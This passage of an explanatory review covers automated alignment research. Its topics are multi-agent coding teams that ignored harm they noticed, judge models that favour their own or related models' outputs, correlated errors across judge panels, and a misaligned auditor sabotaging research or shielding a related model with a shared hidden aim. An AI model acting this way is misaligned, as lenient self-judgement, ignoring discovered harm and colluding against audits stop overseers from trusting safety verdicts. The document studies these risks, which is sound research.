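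In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing one agent alone, or a team on one task, would not have predicted these results.

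Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder kept to its own part, so the team was less likely to test the finished program on real data. Agents that noticed the program was missing sepsis cases were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Averaged over all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

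Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file, helped more. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 26 points on average. Having the manager also write a safety document at the start raised the gain to 32 points. The agents did not test more when they had the document, so it probably worked by making them more cautious.

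The evidence about each agent's behaviour comes from labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned after reading the transcripts. It could see how each run had turned out, which might have biased it towards finding neglect in the runs that went badly, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The safety scores do not depend on these labels. All the agents were also Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

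An automated audit also divides its work among several models. Each could do its part properly while none checks whether the audit as a whole answers the question. The sepsis results suggest giving a named person or agent that job and the authority to change the audit, instead of adding another reviewer at every step.

### Will people's judgement remain necessary?

Leike thinks it may not be a lasting obstacle. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that evaluating research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise models that do most of the work. In his 2026 essay, he suggests that if models lack taste, developers could train them on examples of good research judgement, or let them try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and replicate those many times. He also argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they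 are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, people would still be able to read and understand that model's work.

Some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well without a human starting idea as with one, at least on faults that already had good benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

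The case against relies partly on Leike's own concessions. He has written that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste. His team spent much of 2025 trying to help people supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, without knowing why. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that human judgement is systematically flawed on some of these tasks. Evaluation is then no longer the easy part, because people may repeatedly approve bad research for the same reason.

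*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note originally written for the same institute's alignment team, adds that models learn well from tasks where the outcome shows whether they succeeded, but that alignment may have few tasks where it is safe to find out. Researchers can learn whether a new training method makes a model faster by running it, but to test in the same way whether a very capable model would escape human control if it could, they would have to give it a real opportunity to do so.

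Leike's workarounds would reduce the number of fuzzy judgements people have to make, but not eliminate those judgements. Someone still has to decide which of many findings are interesting, and replication shows only that a result is repeatable, not that the experiment measured the right thing. A model may well acquire good research judgement within a few years, but to show that it has, people would need a way to tell its good judgements from its bad ones on questions where they themselves disagree. So far they can tell the two apart only on the crisper parts of the work.

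## Do models judge themselves and their relatives too kindly?

When people can't easily check a judge model's verdicts, they have to trust it to be fair. Developers often choose a judge from the same family as the model it scores. Claude Mythos 5 judged the audit of its successor, and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which other copies of Opus 4.8 had cheated in their research. If models score themselves and related models too leniently, both results look better than they should.

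In most research on this question, models compare ordinary answers, such as news summaries. Fewer studies cover the safety verdicts that auditors need.

### Separating favouritism from merit

*Self-preference* is how much higher a judge scores its own outputs than people or unrelated judges score them. Without that comparison, a judge that rates its own answers above its rivals' because they are better would look biased.

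Suppose a model compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, with no names attached. People then compare the same pairs.

| | Model votes for its own answer | Model votes for the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the model's answer (60 questions) | 54 | 6 |
| People prefer the rival's answer (40 questions) | 16 | 24 |

The model gives itself 70 wins and people give it 60, so its bias on this measure is 10 points. If we assumed instead that a fair judge would split its votes evenly, we would put the bias at 20.

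The 10 points are the 16 undeserved wins that the model gave itself minus the 6 deserved wins that it did not give itself. An auditor should care mostly about the undeserved wins, because a judge that excuses a related model's faults makes the same kind of error.

Other biases can look like self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judge models with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders, the judges chose the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. They also chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the human annotators. A judge that writes long answers could therefore seem to favour itself when it is favouring length. Researchers can cancel out the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders,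 and can check whether unrelated judges prefer the same long answers just as much.

### Do judges recognise their own writing?

An influential early explanation was that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then pick out their own summaries and say which summaries were better. The models could tell their own summaries from those of people and other models at better than chance rates. When extra training changed how well models recognised their own work, their self-preference tended to change in the same direction.

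If judges favour their own text because they recognise the writing, deleting the author's name from a transcript won't make them impartial. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offered another explanation, which doesn't require recognition. They found that judges give higher scores to text that they find easy to predict, and a model's own text is especially easy for it to predict. A close relative's text is probably fairly predictable too, so a judge could favour it without recognising who wrote it.

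### Bad judgement on hard questions

Both explanations assume the bias is real. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of it is measurement error.

In the invented example, the evidence of favouritism comes from the 40 questions on which the model gave the worse answer. It may have done worse because those questions were too hard for it, in which case it will probably also struggle to judge other models' answers to them, just as a student who can't answer an exam question may do little better if it is made multiple choice. Some of the model's 16 undeserved votes for itself would then be guesses.

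To correct for this, Roytburg and colleagues have the judge compare the rival's answer with a stand-in, another model's answer to the same question that also lost to the rival's. The judge wrote neither answer, so a vote for the stand-in can only be poor judgement. Suppose the model in the example, which voted for its own losing answers on 16 of the 40 questions (40%), votes for the stand-in on 14 (35%). Its self-preference is the difference, 5 percentage points.

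The researchers applied this correction to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. On average, the stand-ins accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed either no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The judges were also about as uncertain when assessing stand-ins as when assessing their own work, which fits the idea that difficulty caused many of the errors.

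The averages hide large differences between judges.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Left after subtracting votes for stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | General knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mathematics | 40.8% | −1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Following instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
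| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row shows a repeat of the test by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng on one of their two collections of articles. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. This result needs some caution because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 is lenient towards other OpenAI models, it would have marked down only GPT-4's worst summaries, which GPT-4 would have had good reason to vote against.

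The bias that remains after the correction is strongest in the larger models, and developers usually choose large, capable models as judges. On coding tasks, Qwen2.5 72B looked like one of the least biased judges before the correction but was the most biased after it. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce the bias, and it seemed to make the Qwen models more biased.

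The correction is imperfect because a stand-in matches the judge's answer only in having lost to the same rival, so one could still be much worse than the other. But stricter ways of choosing stand-ins gave similar results. The judges are also much weaker than the ones developers now use for audits, so the effect sizes in the table are a poor guide to current models. The correction applies to any judge, though, and an uncorrected figure for self-preference is probably too high.

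### Relatives and former students

*PRIMEAPE* (November 2026) offers newer evidence and uses human preferences, not another model's verdicts, as its standard. Mikhailov and colleagues examined twelve pairings in which a judge assessed responses from itself or a related model. They measured how much more the judge favoured those responses than people and unrelated judges did. In nine pairings, self-preference was between 5.2 and 11.0 percentage points.

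How closely a judge was related to the model it scored did not predict its bias well. GPT-5 showed the largest bias, 11.0 points in favour of responses by the much older GPT-4. GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B marked its own down by 3.2. An auditor who knows only that a judge and a target share a developer therefore can't predict the size of the bias, or even its direction.

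These figures may be somewhat too high. Comparing a judge with unrelated judges removes the effect of tastes that all judges share. Unlike a comparison with a stand-in, it does not remove the effect of that particular judge's trouble with hard questions. The human standard is also imperfect, because only one annotator labelled each pair before a second person reviewed it.

A judge can also be related to a model through training data, because developers often train new models on answers written by existing ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the term *preference leakage* for the bias that can arise when the model that wrote the training data, or one of its relatives, later judges the new model. They trained small models on answers from different large models, then had the large models judge these students. Each judge tended to favour its own student. The bias also appeared when the judge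 was descended from the model that wrote the data and, more weakly, when the two came from the same family.

The judges were poor at recognising their students' writing, so they did not need to recognise it to favour it. The students had picked up habits that their judges rated highly. For example, suppose a model that wraps bad news in compliments writes training data for its successor. The successor learns to do the same, and the older model, when judging it for sycophancy, treats the compliments as politeness. In a case like this, favouritism is hard to tell apart from a shared blind spot, which would make the judge miss the fault in anyone's work.

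Preference leakage could affect audits of successive models from one developer. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on data generated by other models, but its description of the training does not name them. If Mythos 5 was one of them, it later judged a model trained partly on its own output. Mythos 5.1 still did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in the audit, so any favouritism was too weak to hide the difference.

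### Asking a model about what it has just done

The largest effects occur when a model judges its own actions within the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared.

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model itself. Suppose an agent at a furniture importer has just emailed the customer list to a stranger. To find out how risky the model thinks this was, a developer can either copy the email into a user turn in a new conversation and ask there, or ask the agent about its last step in the original conversation. The second option is easier to set up, and it takes less compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

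Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on work such as fixing bugs and handling email. Each model showed the bias in at least some settings, rating an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the model's own turn. In one setting, this bias made a judge five times more likely to approve insecure code that the model had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the files.

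Telling a judge who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. The researchers left the code in the user's message and said that the judge had written it, said that another model had written it, or didn't mention an author. A judge's average risk ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions. Telling a model that it wrote something appears to affect its ratings much less than placing the work in the model's own turn of the conversation.

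The judges were most generous to bad work, which made them worse at telling good work from bad. A developer can't fix this by raising the pass mark, as they could if a judge added a point to every score. For example, GPT-5 rated its own code, some of which passed the project's tests and some of which failed. It would rank a working piece of code above a broken one about 99% of the time when it rated the code in a new conversation, 92% when it did so in a follow-up turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

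Individual ratings sometimes moved much further. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts towards a harsher rating were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Developers can easily miss this bias because they often test a judge on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, it ranked working code above broken code about 99% of the time, even when the researchers placed the code in Sonnet's own turn. In the coding tasks, the bias was strong mainly when the judge had written the code itself. This suggests that models recognise their own work in some way, although in the email and web-browsing tests the judge was also somewhat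 lenient towards actions it had never taken.

The study used short, simple tasks and contains few cases in which a model did something seriously wrong unprompted, so the size of the effect in a long working session is uncertain. Developers can largely avoid the bias by copying the action into a new conversation and having the model judge it there. Behavioural audits normally do something similar, since the judge reads a finished transcript rather than its own conversation. The bias is more of a danger for coding agents that review their own changes before submitting them, and for monitors that prompt an agent to say whether its last step was safe.

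Lenient self-ratings are not decisive evidence that a model is deliberately covering something up, because Khullar and colleagues found such ratings in models that were very unlikely to be scheming.

### Tests on safety verdicts

Anthropic tests its own models for favouritism because it relies on them to read transcripts. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, it had several Claude models score transcripts of an AI agent for safety. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's model, but one small model that was not among the judges had produced them all.

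Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient when it believed it was reading Claude's work, especially if its instructions identified it as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An early version of Mythos Preview showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 also has a section on "self-recognition bias", and its executive summary does not list this bias among the model's weaknesses.

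The Mythos Preview test is valuable because the judges gave verdicts on misconduct, as they would in an audit. But it varied only the author's name, which barely affected ratings in the study by Khullar and colleagues. Anthropic deliberately used transcripts from a model that was not among the judges, so no judge read its own work. The test can therefore show that a judge ignores a label, but not that it would treat its own unlabelled work fairly.

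This may explain why the two bodies of evidence seem to disagree about capable models. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, larger models tended to show more self-preference, while in Anthropic's test the strongest models showed the least. The larger models were reacting to their own answers, while the Claude models were reacting to a statement about who had written the text. A capable model could well be better at both ignoring the statement and noticing the style.

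An average can also hide the cases that matter most. A judge that lowered every misconduct score by 0.2 points would hardly affect an audit, but a judge that lowered one score in fifty from 10 to 0 and left the rest alone would show the same average difference. Claude Opus 4's ratings of leaked documents show that swings of nearly this size can happen, at least when a model judges its own earlier turn. Readers would understand the risk much better if developers published the largest shifts along with the average.

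Denamganaï also checked whether favouritism had affected his tests of natural language autoencoders. A small Qwen model had written the accounts that the monitors had to choose between, so he compared the DeepSeek monitor with monitors from the Qwen family. With the autoencoder's text as evidence, the DeepSeek monitor scored 0.615 and a larger Qwen model 0.605, where 0.5 is chance. With the transcript as evidence, they scored 0.999 and 0.988. When the small Qwen model itself served as the monitor, it also did no better than DeepSeek.

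This finding is weaker evidence about whether models favour their own writing than it first appears, because the same Qwen model wrote both the true account and the false ones. A judge that preferred Qwen's style would have favoured all of them, so that preference could not have helped it find the true one. The result does show that favouritism did not distort this experiment, which is what Denamganaï needed to know.

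### From answer quality to safety verdicts

Self-preference tends to be larger when a judge has to rely on taste, such as in deciding whether an agent was tactful, than when it checks a fact, such as whether the agent deleted a file. In *PRIMEAPE*, self-preference averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for how natural a response sounded, but only 1.7 for safety. Mikhailov and colleagues note that other researchers have found more self-preference on qualities such as tone than on whether a response followed its instructions.

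The 1.7-point figure shows that judges rarely rate a relative's response as safer when the two are equally harmful, but it is weak evidence of how they treat serious misconduct. Annotators asked which of two responses was less harmful called 94.6% of the 2,205 pairs a tie. Only about 120 pairs contained any difference in harm, so the judges had few chances to excuse a relative's harmful response. The annotators' guidelines also excluded refusals, and none of the responses came from an agent working with real tools.

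Many safety verdicts also depend on taste. Whether a model flattered a novelist or merely encouraged her is more a question of tone than of fact. For this kind of fault, the figures for overall quality and naturalness may be a better guide than the one for safety. When a model leaks a document or disables a monitor, a judge has a definite event to look for, and the main danger is that a developer uses that same model as the judge.

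The effect of favouritism on an audit depends on what the developer compares. If a Claude judge takes 0.2 points off the misconduct scores of every Claude model, a comparison between two Claude models is unaffected, but a comparison with a competitor's model becomes unfair and the absolute scores become too low. If the judge is more lenient towards closer relatives, even a comparison between Claude models becomes unreliable, because a new model can seem better behaved by being more like its judge.

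Anthropic audited Mythos Preview twice, once with Opus 4.6 as the judge and once with Mythos Preview itself, and the comparisons between models held up both times. This is somewhat reassuring, because a strong bias towards itself should have made Mythos Preview look better in its own audit. But Mythos Preview is the better investigator, so it may also have found more faults, which could have offset some leniency in its scoring. Both judges were also Claude models, so the audits could not reveal any bias they shared.

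A more direct test would use transcripts of real misconduct by agents from several developers, with names removed and human scores as the standard. Judges from each model family would score every transcript in new conversations. The stand-ins that Roytburg and colleagues use would also be useful, since a judge may miss a fault in a relative's transcript simply because the fault is hard to see.

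## How can AI-made safety evidence mislead when no model intends it?

A judge model can be unbiased and still miss a fault. Auditors can add a second judge, which works well if it catches what the first one missed. If both tend to miss the same faults, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a developer combines many AI-run studies into one verdict on whether a new model is safe to release.

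### When two judges miss the same fault

Suppose two judge models each miss 20% of faulty transcripts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same transcript 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two checkers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. The correlation, written ρ, is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the two judges miss exactly the same transcripts. For two judges with the same miss rate p:

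chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 1,000 faulty transcripts, a single judge would miss 200, two independent judges would both miss 40, and these two correlated judges would both miss 120. At ρ = 1, both would miss the same 200, so the second judge adds nothing.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement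 may come from errors in the answer key, since two accurate models would then be marked wrong for the same answer.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. Even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these relationships, more accurate models had more similar errors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

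In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the increase in similarity.

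They also had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct whichever model wrote it, so this pattern can arise without any favouritism towards related models.

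### What is a panel of judges worth?

If one extra judge adds little, a developer might try a large panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges labelled one sentence in each pair as following from the other, contradicting it or doing neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct.

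A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes. For k judges:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

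Some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers, because people often disagree about these sentence pairs. But that doesn't explain most of the result, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same kind of task in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and again found that the panel was worth about two effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of judge models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes. That panel still did better than any of its members, whereas Kohli's best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. So a panel can help, but the number of judges is a poor guide to how much it helps.

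The correlation between two judges' errors also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, the highest of any pair in Kohli's main test. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model on a different set of 62 questions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on one task will be the same when the judges look for deception.

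### Does it help to use a different model family?

Using judges from different model families probably helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's study, the gap was much smaller, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much lowering the correlation between errors reduces shared mistakes. They gave 15 open models from five families true and false claims from five datasets, then trained linear probes on the models' activations to tell whether each claim was true. Pairing probes from different model families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted as true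 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two judges that each miss 20% of faults, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's miss rate to 15% reduces the joint miss rate to 6.8%. Using a model from a different family is therefore not worthwhile if it is a noticeably worse judge. Gorbett and colleagues found that individual pairs differed far more than family labels would suggest, jointly accepting between 0.5% and 29% of false claims.

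Probes that read two models' activations made errors that were at least as correlated as those in the models' written verdicts. The two probes jointly accepted fewer false claims, 9.1% compared with 13.3% for the written verdicts, because they were more accurate. An auditor who adds a probe to a judge model may therefore improve accuracy without making the check more independent.

With three or more judges, even knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough. This invented example has two panels, and each judge misses faults in two of four transcripts.

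| | Judge 1 misses | Judge 2 misses | Judge 3 misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None |
| Panel B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Transcript 1 |

On both panels, any two judges share exactly one missed fault, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But only Panel B has a fault that all three judges miss.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, and a problem with an incorrect official answer would also look like a failure by every model.

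### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose every judge on a panel gives a transcript two extra points for honesty whenever the agent is polite. The scores would be the same if polite agents really were two points more honest and the judges scored them accurately. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the general result that disagreement between judges can reveal their individual errors, but the scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. Finding a shared error takes outside information, such as a program that can verify what the agent did. A stronger judge model is a less reliable substitute, because its own mistakes would look like errors shared by the whole panel.

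The problem gets worse when a developer uses the scores to choose between versions of a model. If judges rate 150 versions and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, the winner may be the version that benefits most from the judges' shared error. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, the upper limit on how much this can inflate the winner's score grows slowly with the number of versions, rising by about half when that number goes from 10 to 150.

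Asking one model the same question many times doesn't solve the problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the sets of answers, at least four fifths agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but repetition still can't correct a mistake that a model makes consistently.

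Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. An auditor could similarly ask, in separate questions, whether an agent deceived the user and whether it was honest throughout. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It misses shared errors when both models answer consistently, as when two judges call a deceptive agent honest and also deny that it deceived anyone.

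### From missed faults to a wrong verdict

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this concern to a whole research programme. They imagine that each generation of AI agents helps research the safety of the next. The agents' studies feed into an overall estimate of the chance that the new model is *scheming*, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden aim. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps assess its successor. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong. Their argument has five main premises.

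1. *Researchers have to infer safety from proxies.* They can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, models with planted faults and activation probes, and then judge what the results imply about the real model.

2. *People are bad at supervising that inference.* Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise even without a clear test of success, since almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus. A *hard-to-supervise task* is one on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. As an example of such flawed judgement, Bowkis and colleagues point to the nineteenth-century physicists who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", despite a lack of evidence.

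3. *Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss.* Suppose an agent's work contains 80 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they wouldn't. If training on reviewers' feedback removes nine tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 28 remain. The work is much better than before, but the share of errors that reviewers can't see has risen from 20% to 71%. Some errors may also be unlike any that a person would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model under test what the test is for.

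4. *The evidence is correlated.* Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make similar mistakes, and their studies may rely on the same methods and assumptions. Agents can also produce far more studies than people can, which makes the connections between them harder to trace.

5. *Developers may not be able to correct a mistaken release.* Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because experiments contradicted it. If the only decisive experiment is to release a dangerous model, the correction may come too late.

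### Ten studies or one?

Combining sound studies wrongly can produce a false conclusion. Suppose researchers begin with a 10% chance that a model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 9. Ten studies then find nothing wrong, and each would halve the odds on its own.

If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming halve ten times, ending at 1 to 9,216, or a chance of about 0.01%. But if all ten depend on one assumption and together count as a single study, the odds halve only once, ending at 1 to 18, or a chance of about 5%. That is nearly 500 times higher, although the studies and their results are the same. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, in which ten papers all rely on one theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

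In practice, researchers may be fairly confident in the shared assumption but not certain. Suppose an honest model would pass all ten studies. If the assumption is true, a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one, but there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and a scheming model would pass them all. After ten clean results, the chance of scheming is about 1.1%. Another hundred studies of the same kind would barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the assumption. A single study that tested the assumption could be more informative than all of those.

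Researchers can easily see some dependencies, such as two papers that use the same interpretability technique, but others are harder to find. As with the two panels of judges, a group of studies can fail together even if no two of them look related. A dependency can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

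The measurements of models' mistakes make this premise plausible, but they come mostly from quizzes and labelling tasks. They don't measure how closely the errors in ten AI-run safety studies would be correlated, so nobody yet knows whether ten such studies would provide closer to as much evidence as one independent study or as ten.

### How well do the premises hold up?

Human researchers also share assumptions and make correlated errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but argue that errors in AI-made research will be harder to find. Kohli's study offers some support, since simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. However, the comparison favoured people because it treated whatever answer most of them had chosen as correct. Alignment researchers may also be less independent than people labelling sentences,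 because they read the same papers and often know each other.

Developers could also allow for errors by giving AI-made studies less weight. If each of the ten studies reduced the odds of scheming by a tenth instead of a half, treating them as independent would give a 3.7% chance of scheming, compared with 9.1% if they really counted as one study. The error would be far smaller than before. But even ten independent studies would then provide little reassurance, so developers would gain much less from automating the research.

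Some alignment work has measurable results, as in the experiments where a program scored agents' repairs of known faults. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even measurable work contains many judgements. An agent that runs a red-teaming exercise has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and what a strange transcript means. Both points can be right, since a score can show that a repair reduced sycophancy on a benchmark, but someone still has to judge what that implies for a more capable model in a different situation.

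Researchers can also test their methods on weaker models, whose misbehaviour people can recognise. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this works today, partly because current models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. They worry that a method that works on models people can check might fail on models they can't. Training agents on easier tasks has the same weakness. An agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it could learn the wrong thing. Researchers would also need a way to recognise a good new test to tell whether the training had worked.

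The premise about mistaken releases applies less to today's models. For example, OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. A developer can correct a mistake like that if it notices the problem in time and still controls the model. The premise is much stronger for a model that could do irreversible harm or prevent its own withdrawal.

Other proposals try to make the difficult judgements easier. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers until a person has to judge only one disputed step. *Decomposition* divides a question into smaller parts that people can check separately. Bowkis and colleagues think both could help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But someone might still have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a model with a planted fault apply to the next model, and experts may disagree about that too.

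Combining the answers is another problem. Debate works most naturally when a conclusion follows logically from a series of steps, so that one false step is enough to defeat it. A safety assessment combines many uncertain results, and the total can be wrong even if every step is correct, because the results depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping these dependencies as engineers do when they assess safety-critical systems, using a *Bayesian belief network*. This is a diagram that links each uncertain claim to the claims it depends on. Researchers could then calculate the effect of a shared assumption, but only if they had identified it and included it in the network.

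Researchers have also proposed having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. The condensed version would be scored on how accurately another agent could predict the original conclusions from it. This would give reviewers much less to read and fewer dependencies to trace. But if the original studies all relied on the same false assumption, a condensed version that repeated it could still score very well.

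## What if the model doing the checking is itself misaligned?

Bowkis and colleagues imagined agents that make honest mistakes. A model could also commit *research sabotage*, which means deliberately weakening or distorting the safety work it is asked to do. If a model helps audit a related model that shares its aims, it can make that model look safer than it is. Trust in a clean result then depends partly on whether the checker is honest, and the only evidence of that may be an earlier audit of the same kind.

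### How much a shared aim weakens a clean result

Suppose 50 of 1,000 new models have a hidden aim that their developer would not want. An honest auditor catches 60% of them and never flags a sound model. It passes 970 models, 20 of which have a hidden aim, so the chance that a model is misaligned falls from 5% before the audit to 2.1% if it passes.

Now suppose the auditor is closely related to the models it checks, and it shares the aim of half the misaligned ones and lets them through. It catches only 15, and 3.6% of the models that pass are misaligned. If the auditor always shared the target's aim, that figure would stay at 5%, and passing the audit would be no evidence that a model is aligned.

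The damage a misaligned auditor does depends on how often it has the same aim as the target. A fresh copy of the target would share any aim the target has. An earlier version might not, if the aim arose in later training. A model from another developer could have a hidden aim of its own, but it has less obvious reason to protect the target.

The possibility that one Claude model is protecting another makes only reassuring results less valuable. It can't explain a report that the other model deceived a user.

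### Aim, opportunity, skill and an absent check

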